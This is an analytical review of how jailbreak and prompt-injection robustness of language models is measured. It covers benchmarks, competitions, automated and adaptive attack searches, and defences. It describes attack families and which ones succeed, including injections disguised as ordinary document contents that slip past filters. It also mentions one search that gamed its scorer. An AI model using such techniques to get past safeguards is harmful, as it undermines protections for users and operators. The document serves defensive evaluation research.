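When a search favours attacks that have already succeeded, the resulting mix of attacks is evidence about the model it targeted. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building attacks from the WildTeaming collection of requests and tactics. One picks combinations at random, and the other learns from the judge's verdicts which combinations to try next. Across 10,000 attacks on Llama-3-70B, the random method succeeded 8.8% of the time, and the more aggressive of two learning versions succeeded 45.0% of the time. The tactics that the learning version came to favour roughly indicate where Llama-3-70B is weak, but other models may have different weaknesses.

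Another problem with a published library is that q_k describes the past. Developers read the same papers as attackers and can train against the techniques in them. A well-known technique may therefore achieve little against a recent model. For example, Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8.

Caution about misuse can instead lead publishers to release attacks that understate a model's weaknesses. The organisers of the 2026 competition released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, choosing only attacks that did not transfer to any closed model. They gave the full data only to the British and American government institutes. Someone who runs the public set against a closed model should expect almost no bypasses, even though participants broke every closed model tested in the competition.

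### Attacks that work on several models

An attack that breaks many separately trained models looks less like an accident of one model or one library. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested when attacks transfer between models. The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave ten responses to each of the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1. An attack's strength on a model is its mean score over the ten responses, and it counts as a success if the highest of the ten scores is at least 0.5.

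They then measured how similarly two models represent text, using 10,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that lay closest to it in the model's internal representation. If G is the set of all such neighbouring pairs in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity of the models is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the share of neighbouring pairs that the two have in common.

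The last step tested how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another. The measure is the probability that an attack that works on the second model was stronger on the first than an attack that fails on the second, and guessing would give 0.5. Prediction was never poor between highly similar models, though it was also good between some dissimilar ones. Prediction quality tracked similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

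Angell and colleagues also tried to produce this effect deliberately. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the imitator's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful instructions. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong attacks on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, and are not quirks of one model's safety training.

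The experiment makes that reading plausible, but another is possible. Training on refusals may have made the imitators harder to attack, so that fewer attacks counted as strong. The ones that did would then have been better attacks, which would transfer more easily anyway.

In the 2026 competition, how well attacks transferred depended heavily on how robust their original target was. The 44 collected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated these figures, but that doesn't explain why attacks transferred so much better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. A bypass is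 therefore fair evidence about models weaker than the one it broke, but not much evidence about stronger ones.

Transfer still doesn't show which family of attacks is most dangerous. Angell and colleagues ran one library against all 20 models, so any gap or imbalance in it affected every result alike. Transfer also makes agreement between models weaker evidence, because ten similar models that fall to the same prompt may share a single fault. A single template can also supply many of a library's attacks. In 2026, one contestant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

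### Competitions and automated runs

Public competitions provide a partly independent check, because the contestants choose their own attacks. In the 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* breaks the success rates down by type of violation and by whether the attack was a direct message or an indirect injection.

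| Violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

Indirect injection did three to nine times better in all three categories. A difference this large and consistent is hard to attribute to the mix of attacks, although contestants chose which route to try.

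The ranking of the violations is less robust. Confidentiality is the weakest area in the last column because a larger share of its attacks were indirect. If each pooled rate is a weighted average of the two rates beside it, indirect attacks made up about 42% of the total for confidentiality and 36% for prohibited actions. At 42% for both, prohibited actions would have had a pooled rate of 18% and ranked as the weakest area. The ranking therefore depended on the mix of attacks, even though human attackers had chosen them freely for a month.

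Success rates from different competitions can't be compared directly either. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time in 2025 and 3.2% of the time in 2026, on the same firm's platform. The models had changed, and in 2026 the attack usually also had to stay hidden from the user. The rates also have different denominators, user sessions in 2025 and attempts in 2026.

When the organisers in 2026 reran their collected attacks as a fixed test, they in effect compared a competition with an automated suite. Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust in the competition, but in the rerun Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both failed more often than Gemini. The most successful technique also changed, although the gaps between techniques were small. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate in the competition, at 4.3%, but in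 the rerun it reached 27% while three other techniques reached about 30%. The rerun contained only attacks that had already worked once, most of them on weaker models.

People and programs can also be good at different things. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges hosted by Dreadnode, their employer. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation helped most on challenges that required systematic search, and less on those that required creative reasoning. An automated suite may therefore overstate how exposed a system is to human attackers when an attack requires systematic search, and understate it when an attack requires creative reasoning.

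The size of the gap is uncertain, because the users who write scripts may be more skilled or more persistent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution about such comparisons: open competitions attract many beginners, who pull down the average for humans, and an automated attempt costs so much less than a human one that counting attempts can mislead.

Several kinds of evidence seem to agree with automated suites about personas. Personas came first in Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, role play is among the most common themes in the chat logs, and Google's reports repeatedly mention invented identities. But the logs and reports show only how popular the technique is, while the Llama Scout run measured how often it succeeds. This agreement is a good reason to include personas in a library, but only weak support for putting them at the top of a list of repairs.

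### From a fault to a weakest point

A verified bypass fully proves only one of the four claims in the opening section, that the system can be broken. It doesn't give a failure rate. If the same attack repeatedly breaks one system and fails on another, the results can support a comparison between the two, but only for that attack.

A bypass does not show that the rest of the system is sound. If 300 attacks drawn at random from one family all fail, attacks from that family probably succeed less than 1% of the time. Those failures are not evidence about a family that nobody tried, so a bypass in one place can't establish that the system is weakest there.

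Microsoft's team made a claim of that kind about a model that accepts both images and text, reporting that the image input was much more vulnerable than the text input. The team had tried a variety of techniques and found that the model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. A single successful image could not have shown this difference.

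## The view that libraries should be built to a sampling plan

People who write benchmarks and standards often argue that testers should choose the makeup of an attack library on purpose, rather than distrust it as the sceptic does or ignore it as the fault-finder does. On this view, testers should decide before a run which kinds of attack to include and how many of each, as a polling firm fixes its sample before it calls anyone. They should then publish the plan and the reasons for it with the results.

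The most developed attempt is the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared tests for AI systems. Contributors include staff from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as well as academics. MLCommons published three versions between October 2025 and October 2026.

### The Resilience Gap

For v0.5, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, the consortium's existing safety test, and put them to 39 open-weight language models. They then rewrote every request with every one of their attack tactics and sent the results to the same models. The same judge assessed both sets of responses. The headline figure is the Resilience Gap:

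Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

The models responded safely to 79.9% of the plain requests and 60.1% of the rewritten ones, a gap of 19.8 points.

A raw success rate counts every unsafe response to an attack, including those that the plain request would have produced anyway. The Resilience Gap subtracts these. It also counts single responses both with and without the attack, so extra tries don't raise an attack's score. But a model that already fails on many plain requests has less room to get worse, so a small gap can mean either strong defences or weak ones.

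Two of the tactics lowered safety scores a great deal, and one barely lowered them. Because version 0.5 counts all tactics equally, adding weak ones makes every model look safer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics", and that the tactics should represent how people attack systems in actual use. Version 0.5 has no procedure for choosing them that way.

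### A taxonomy of mechanisms

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents the consortium's version 0.7, which sets out the categories from which later versions would sample but contains no scores. In its announcement, MLCommons (2026) calls the design of this taxonomy "a first-order methodological commitment, not an afterthought". The paper argues that informal collections contain too many well-known attacks, such as role-play templates, and too few less visible ones. Without fixed categories, a better score in the next release may only reflect a change in the attacks.

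The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Perturbation attacks change the wording or spelling of a request but keep its meaning, either by hand or with reusable changes found by automated search. Encoding Abuse covers encodings, Unicode tricks, and wrappers that place the request inside a structured format such as a data file. Overt Carriers are either direct orders to ignore the rules or templates such as role-play. Composition and Ordering attacks surround a request with harmless context or assemble it from fragments.

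Each attack is classified only under its dominant mechanism. Two people who follow the rules should therefore label a prompt the same way, and no attack is counted twice. However, the taxonomy excludes prompts that mix techniques so thoroughly that none dominates, even though mixing is an obvious tactic for attackers.

MLCommons also keeps attacks separate from hazards. A hazard is the kind of harm a response could do, such as helping with a violent crime, and an attack is the method of getting that response. Testers can combine any attack with any hazard, so they can put the same requests through every category of attack. This removes the problem garak's developers warn about, that scores from different probes aren't comparable because each probe uses its own prompts.

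The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit into one English message typed by the user, which leaves out indirect prompt injection and attacks that unfold over a conversation. A ranking of systems based on it may not hold for those attacks. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with both single messages and conversations, and the two attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in conversations, while Amazon's three Nova models did better.

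### The first full run

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) carried out the plan on eight open-weight models picked by number of downloads. Three had at most 31 billion parameters and five were larger. The 264 seed prompts cover eleven hazards, with 24 prompts for each.

To find the seeds, the team ran about 12,000 AILuminate prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It preferred prompts that most systems had handled safely, which left room for attacks to cause more unsafe responses. Two reviewers then chose the final 24 per hazard, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform. This process discards every request that all 12 systems refused, so the benchmark doesn't show whether attacks can break the firmest refusals.

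The team implemented 12 published attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. It excluded the only deceptive framing attack because the automated judge could not assess it properly. Across the other 11, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points.

Role-play and templates had the highest rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers at 32.8%. Encodings, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%.

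The gap differed sharply between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, and the overall mean of 7.57 across all eight implies an average of about −0.5 for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the transformed requests, or given harmful answers in a form that the judge missed. Maple and colleagues say that their results cannot separate these explanations.

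The panel of models needs a sampling plan as much as the library does. MLCommons aimed for five models in each size class, but two of the ten it selected became unavailable. If it had tested five in each class and the class averages had stayed the same, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

The ranking of hazards also changed between releases:

| Hazard | v1.0 unsafe at baseline | v1.0 unsafe under attack | v1.0 gap (points) | v0.5 gap (points) |
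|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 19.33 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 23.51 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 25.71 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 15.25 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 6.41 |

Of the eleven hazards that both versions cover, hate had the largest gap in v0.5 and the eighth largest in v1.0, while violent crimes moved from eighth to first. The rank correlation over all eleven is only about 0.32. The models, seeds, attacks and judge all differed between versions, so nobody can tell which of them changed the ranking. The samples are also small. With 24 seeds and eight models, the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three responses out of 192.

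The judge also made errors on 859 responses labelled by people, missing 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with these error rates would report a failure rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never failed, but the benchmark reports rates of 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, so readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. They also cannot tell whether false alarms were more common for some categories of attack, such as role-play, where a safe story may look like a harmful answer.

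### How much rests on one representative

Eleven attacks can cover at most eleven of the 17 mechanisms, so at least six have no reported result. The attacks must also cover seven categories, so at least three categories have only one attack each. The paper does not identify those categories.

A category's result can depend heavily on which attack represents it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues repeated their role-play attack with two other templates. After three rounds, success on Mistral-7B was 53% with role-play, 55% with an appeal to logic and 69% with an appeal to authority. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 61%, 64% and 75%. They also cite an attack that presents requests as computer code, whose success rate against Claude 2 was 24% in Python and 74% in Go.

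In v1.0, the success rate for wrappers was 18 to 21 points higher than for the four weakest categories. The choice of template changed success rates by almost that much, and the choice of programming language changed them by far more. These results come from different models and judges, and the examples may be unusually sensitive. Still, they make it unsafe to rank categories by one attack each, and the three-point difference between role-play and wrappers means very little.

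To choose between versions of an attack, MLCommons tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rate. This rule is reasonable, since an attacker would also use the best version available, and it is the same for every attack. But it favours attacks with many documented settings, because each setting is another chance of a high score. The sample is also small. If each model answered each prompt once, a setting with a true success rate of 35% would typically score about 7 percentage points too high or too low.

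The choice of trial models may matter more. Two of the three were small, at 7 and 9 billion parameters, and settings that work best on a small model may not work best on a large one. Encodings are the clearest case. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoded attacks may have low success rates because models fail to decode the requests, not because they refuse them.

The category ranking is a reasonable guide to which published attacks work, on average, on this panel, but a less reliable guide to where any one model is weakest. The larger models were on average no less safe under attack than at baseline, so the three smaller models may have produced most of the differences between categories. Each model's results by category would show whether they did, but MLCommons withholds them.

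The best check on the representatives would be to run several attacks in every category and compare the spread of results within categories to the spread between them. If results vary as much within categories as between them, the categories are not useful for deciding what to repair. MLCommons describes v1.0 as a "design study", meant to estimate how much each part of the test adds to the variation in results, and plans more attacks for v1.1.

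### What the weights should represent

A sampling plan also has to set how much each kind of attack counts. With equal weights, the overall rate estimates how often a system fails when someone picks a category at random. Equal weights favour no category, but the result depends on how the categories are drawn. Two of the four MLCommons families, Perturbation and Encoding Abuse, mostly alter the form of a request, so weighting the families equally gives such attacks half of the total. Giarrusso and colleagues, who labelled the students' attacks in Rome, sort jailbreaks into seven families. Only one of these, obfuscation, mainly disguises the request, so equal weights would give disguise a seventh of the total. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, use a grid of targets and techniques, which would divide the total differently again.

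The level of the taxonomy at which results are averaged also matters. Wrappers and encodings both belong to Encoding Abuse, while role-play and direct overrides both belong to Overt Carriers. If the two categories in each family count equally, the v1.0 averages are between 22% and 24% for Encoding Abuse and between 24% and 25% for Overt Carriers. A developer who saw only these averages would think the two families were about equally serious and might start work on encodings, which were among the least effective attacks in the test.

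Weighting attacks by real use would instead estimate how often a system will fail against the attacks it faces in service. The taxonomy gives each mechanism a prevalence value, but this measures how often the mechanism appears in the evidence used to build the taxonomy, which came from scholarly databases and curated online lists of attacks. Maple and colleagues gave priority to sources with features such as a clear threat model, reproducible materials or measured success. The values therefore reflect what researchers and practitioners write up. A simple trick that thousands of people use may appear in far fewer papers than an elaborate method that no criminal has tried.

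Companies that run AI services are better placed to measure how often attacks are used, since their logs contain failed attempts as well as successful ones. But even good logs go out of date. If a developer fixes the most commonly exploited weakness, attackers will turn to something else, and weights based on old logs will make the system look safer than it is.

Weighting by harm measures how much damage a system's failures could do, rather than how often it fails. The weights should apply mainly to hazards, since the same attack can serve a trivial request or a catastrophic one. In v1.0, all eleven hazards have the same number of seeds, so sexual content counts as much as indiscriminate weapons. If only weapons counted, the Resilience Gap would be 14.20 points instead of 7.57. MLCommons considered severity when deciding which results to publish, but not in the scoring.

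FAR.AI, a research organisation, focuses much more on harm. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models that covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. Estimating this cost doesn't require weights for attack families, because a sensible attacker takes the cheapest route. But a company can't use the estimate to judge how a model handles hate speech or self-harm, which most chatbots are far more likely to encounter.

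Any average over attacks can mislead when attackers can choose which attack to use. Suppose a system always fails against one of eight categories and never fails against the other seven. With equal weights, its failure rate is 12.5%, but an attacker who knows which category works will succeed every time.

No single set of weights is right for everyone. An operator who wants to forecast incidents needs weights based on use, and a government worried about weapons needs weights based on harm, along with the success rate of the strongest attack. A developer choosing what to repair should start with the separate, unweighted rates. All three need rates broken down by attack category and hazard for the system they use. Version 1.0 gives only an overall result for each system, and its results by hazard and by category are averages over all eight systems.

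### Secret attacks and outside checks

MLCommons withholds the breakdown partly because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for it. It keeps the attacks secret because publishing them could help people misuse the models, and because developers could train against them without making their models more robust in general. The consortium therefore publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but not the names of the attacks, the transformed prompts, the code or the models that make up the judge.

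This is hard to reconcile with the case for a sampling plan. The v0.7 paper criticizes existing benchmarks partly because outside auditors can't verify whether they represent the range of possible attacks. Anyone can now inspect the MLCommons categories, but outsiders still can't check whether the attack chosen for a category represents it well, or whether the team implemented that attack properly. Poor implementation is a real possibility, since the team could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the original papers.

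Maple and colleagues disclose an error that an outsider would miss. Their rules bar testing any model that helped to create or tune the attacks. After the run, they found that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems under test, had done both. They kept it in and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change its grade, but readers have to take that calculation on trust.

MLCommons says that authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations under this arrangement. A review by someone with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

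Maintainers of secret attack libraries could still publish the number of attacks in each category and the spread of their success rates. This would give an attacker almost no help, and it would let readers see which category rates rest on a single attack.

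## The view that adaptive attacks should replace fixed libraries

A sampling plan improves the choice of attacks, but testers still choose them before seeing how the system responds. Many security researchers consider this the basic mistake. They argue that a low success rate on a fixed list shows only that the system resists the attacks on that list. In their view, testers should instead use adaptive attacks to search for the particular system's failures, as a determined attacker would.

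The argument starts from how computer security defines a strong defence: the best attacker within some limit on time and money cannot beat it, even knowing how it works. Let A be the set of attacks open to such an attacker, L a library, and p(a) the chance that attack a succeeds. Every attack in L is also in A, so

max p(a) over L ≤ max p(a) over A

and, errors by the judge aside, a library can understate the worst case but never overstate it. If only the maximum matters, the weighting problem also disappears, because it makes no difference how many role-play attacks the library holds for each injection. But a search reaches only part of A as well, so it too gives a lower bound.

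The view comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that defences against such images that scored well against fixed attacks often failed once the attacker adapted to them. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Croce and Hein then published AutoAttack, an ensemble of different attacks that needs no manual tuning, which gave the field a strong test that everyone could run in the same way.

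Gradient-based attacks work well on image models but poorly on language models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr took an attack that uses gradients to choose each change to its text and made it choose at random instead. On a small Qwen model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the original.

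### How far static and adaptive scores differ

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, USENIX Security 2026) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. AgentDojo's static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. A search in which a second language model kept revising earlier attempts succeeded 96% of the time.

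Some of this gap comes from the number of tries. The search had up to 800 for each scenario, while the static attack was a single template. On GPT-5 Mini, that template never worked, with or without a defence, and the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. But zero successes in 80 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and even at a 1% rate, 800 independent tries would almost always produce a success. A fairer comparison would give the search and a varied fixed library 800 tries each.

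*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed far fewer tries. Its search starts from existing injections. An optimizer model reads a ranked list of past attempts, guesses why each worked or failed, and writes a new one. The only feedback is the number of user requests during which the injection worked. After six rounds, the search keeps the best new injection for each combination of attacker's goal and position in the data. That one injection has to work whatever the user asked for, because a real attacker would not know the request in advance.

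Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on 389 cases from AgentDojo. The results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, were as follows.

| Defence | Approach | Static success rate | AutoDojo success rate | User tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
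| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard tied with CaMeL for first place under the static attack but fell to sixth under the search. The other nine defences stayed in nearly the same order, with only two adjacent pairs swapping places. PIGuard deletes sentences that read like instructions to an AI, and the static template consists of such sentences, so testing with that one kind of injection made a narrow defence look general. The search got past PIGuard with text that looked like ordinary document contents, such as the payment details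 on a bill.

CaMeL and ROPE track where the values in a tool call came from and can block an action that depends on untrusted content, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. Ma and three co-authors also designed ROPE, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence. Nasr and colleagues left out a related class of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside data, because the attacks would be bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their finding that adaptive attacks defeat nearly every defence therefore depends partly on which defences they selected.

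On stronger models the gap can be small. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 0.3% of cases under the static attack and 1.8% under AutoDojo. AutoDojo can even do worse than the static attack. An undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 34.7% of cases under AutoDojo and 50.4% under the static attack. This happens because Ma and colleagues forbid AutoDojo to return one of its starting attacks unchanged, so that they can measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so a tester who wants the worst case should run the static attacks too.

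### Loosely specified tasks

AutoDojo also locates weakness in a way most attack libraries cannot, because it sorts the user's requests, instead of the attacks, by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details. Others specify the action but leave a detail, such as the amount of a payment, to a document. The least specific requests leave the action itself to outside content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

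On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with a missing detail and 54.2% of the loosest. Ma and colleagues explain that once a user has handed over the choice of action, an injection no longer has to look like a command. The static attack failed everywhere under PIGuard, so it could not reveal this pattern. Without a defence, it produced the same order (43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%), so the pattern could be found there without an adaptive search.

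The evidence about the loosest requests is thin. They account for only 24 of the 389 cases and come from just four user tasks, three in the messaging service and one in the bank. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 114 such cases, and the pattern appeared in two of its three groups of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, requests with a missing detail were the most exposed, at 65.5%, followed by the loosest at 52.6%. Fully specified requests were again much safer, at 23.6%. The finding that fully specified requests are safer looks solid, but the order of the other two categories varies with the model and the tasks.

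### Searching for variety

A search rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second weakness instead of exploiting the first one again. Researchers have tried several ways to fix this.

One option is to keep an archive of attacks. The search used by Nasr and colleagues follows the MAP-Elites algorithm, which divides possible attacks into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best attack found in each cell. A mediocre attack stays in the archive if nothing better shares its cell, and later attempts can build on it. Their cells depend on an attack's length and how different it is from others. This keeps the search from getting stuck, but it doesn't ensure that every attack family is tested fairly. The tester would have to define the cells by family to ensure that.

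Another is to make novelty part of the goal. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search that aims at discovery across several categories of vulnerability, subject to requirements of coverage, diversity, novelty and reproducibility. In a simple version of the idea, an attack a would score

s(a) + β·d(a)

where s(a) is its success, d(a) is its distance from the nearest attack already found, and β sets how much variety is worth. The result then depends on how the tester measures distance. If distance reflects wording, a hundred paraphrases of one trick can look varied.

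Zymet and colleagues at Capital One build exploration into the learning method described earlier. Each trial starts with 500 request-tactic pairs drawn at random from about 672 million possible pairs. A small neural network estimates each pair's chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ². The method draws a score for each pair from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then uses the pair with the highest score. A pair can therefore be chosen because similar pairs have worked or because few similar pairs have been tried. After an attacker model turns the pair into a prompt, the network learns from the judge's verdict. The method never reuses a successful pair.

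One setting controls how much weight the uncertainty gets. Zymet and colleagues compared an exploring version, an exploiting version and random choice over 10,000 trials each on Llama-3-70B.

| | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
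| Average similarity of the requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

All three had the same number of trials and drew on the same stock, so the extra successes come from learning, not repetition. But the exploiting version got more than four successes from each request it broke, and its requests were more alike, concentrating on medical and health topics. The exploring version found about a third as many successes, but they came from more requests and with almost no loss of variety. A team that looks only at the success rate would choose the exploiting version, though the exploring one gives a better picture of how widely the model fails.

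### What a search inherits

In the exploring version's results, fictional framing accounts for 31% of the successful tactics and role-play for 27%. Because these are shares of successes, they may only reflect how often the search tried each family, not where Llama-3-70B is weak. Zymet and colleagues note that the topics and tactics they found reflect those in the WildTeaming collection, which supplied the stock. Help Net Security concludes in *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* that the method finds known classes of weakness more efficiently.

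In a transfer experiment, Zymet and colleagues trained the exploiting version on Llama-3-70B and ran it, without retraining, on the much smaller Mistral-7B. It succeeded 55.5% of the time, almost as often as a version trained on Mistral-7B itself (56.7%). The version trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B, well above random choice but well below the 45.0% from training on Llama-3-70B itself. So much of what the search learned on Llama-3-70B was not specific to that model, though some of it was. This raises a further doubt, because the shared part may reflect a weakness common to both models, or it may come from the test, since both runs used the same stock, attacker model and judge. A search will learn to favour requests that readily lead the judge to report harm, and one of the published successes is a reply recommending exercise as a substitute for therapy.

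Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand because one search had exploited its scoring rule. Against one defence, the attacker model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which was little evidence of whether the defence worked.

Other searches also start with existing material, even if it is only a list of ideas. AutoDojo gives its optimizer a short menu of strategies, and Hofer and colleagues give their attacker model a catalogue of injection techniques. In the Llama Scout run, Dheekonda and colleagues gave their adaptive algorithms only five transforms. Nasr and colleagues' search tried encodings, several languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and they noticed no entirely new strategy. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play against other models. Its attacks appeared strongly diverse on inspection, but according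 to the paper, people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model missed.

The attacker model's safety training also narrows the search. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the attacker, about 47% of the failed searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal. Sometimes the model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection. Presenting the task as a defensive security assessment and penalising refusals cut the 47% figure to about 23%. If an attacker model refuses more often on some subjects than on others, the system under test will look safer on those subjects.

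### Changing the attacker

Hofer and colleagues ran the same search with GPT-5 and with GPT-5 mini as the attacker, changing nothing else. When one injection had to work across many tasks, the success rate on the small Qwen model was 45.2% with GPT-5 and 10.7% with GPT-5 mini. On GPT-5 as the target, the rates were 4.7% and 0.4%. The choice of attacker mattered much less when each task could have its own injection (44.6% against 36.6% on Qwen). A tester with the weaker attacker could have reported that GPT-5 was practically immune to general-purpose injections.

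The choice of optimizer mattered less in AutoDojo. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 28.0% and two DeepSeek models reached 26.2% and 24.9%, though none of the three was best on every group of tasks. All three are capable models, so this doesn't contradict Hofer and colleagues' result.

These are changes in the overall rate. The results are more encouraging for the location of the weak points, which mostly stayed the same. When Ma and colleagues tested five models without a defence, the messaging tasks were the weakest of the three groups under both the static attack and the search on four of them. On the fifth, GPT-4o-mini, the weakest group changed from messaging to banking. Hofer and colleagues also found the messaging tasks weakest on Qwen, under both a plain planted instruction and their best search. They conclude that automated attacks mostly amplify existing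 differences. But all these tests use AgentDojo's tasks, and the attacker's goals in the messaging group may simply be easier to achieve.

A short search can also make some tasks look safer than they are, as it did for travel tasks with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. After six rounds, the attack success rate was 8.6% on travel tasks and 15.2% on messaging tasks. Doubling the rounds raised the overall rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. Most of the gain came from travel, while the other two groups had levelled off. If all of the gain came from travel, the rate there would have reached about 16%, level with messaging.

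There is also good evidence that a search can find weaknesses specific to its target. On Qwen, injections that posed as orders from someone in authority often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored these, and the attacks that succeeded against it looked like the contents of an expected document or a necessary step in the user's task. A fixed library of false orders would have missed this weakness in GPT-5. But the search stopped at its first success, so it would rarely have reached the subtler attacks on Qwen. The results therefore can't show that Qwen is weaker against false orders than against disguised documents.

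Two searches with nearly the same success rate can also differ in how many cases they break. On GPT-5, injections written for one task succeeded 4.5% of the time and general-purpose ones 4.7%. Yet over four runs, the general-purpose search broke about 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attack goal at least once, while the task-specific search broke about 14%.

People still find failures that searches miss. Nasr and colleagues gave 29 scenarios to both a search and human contestants. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Testing with the search alone would therefore have marked nine scenarios as safe that somebody could break. The comparison favours the humans, since up to 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once and its results vary a lot between runs. The best individual among those who attempted all 29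 reached 75%.

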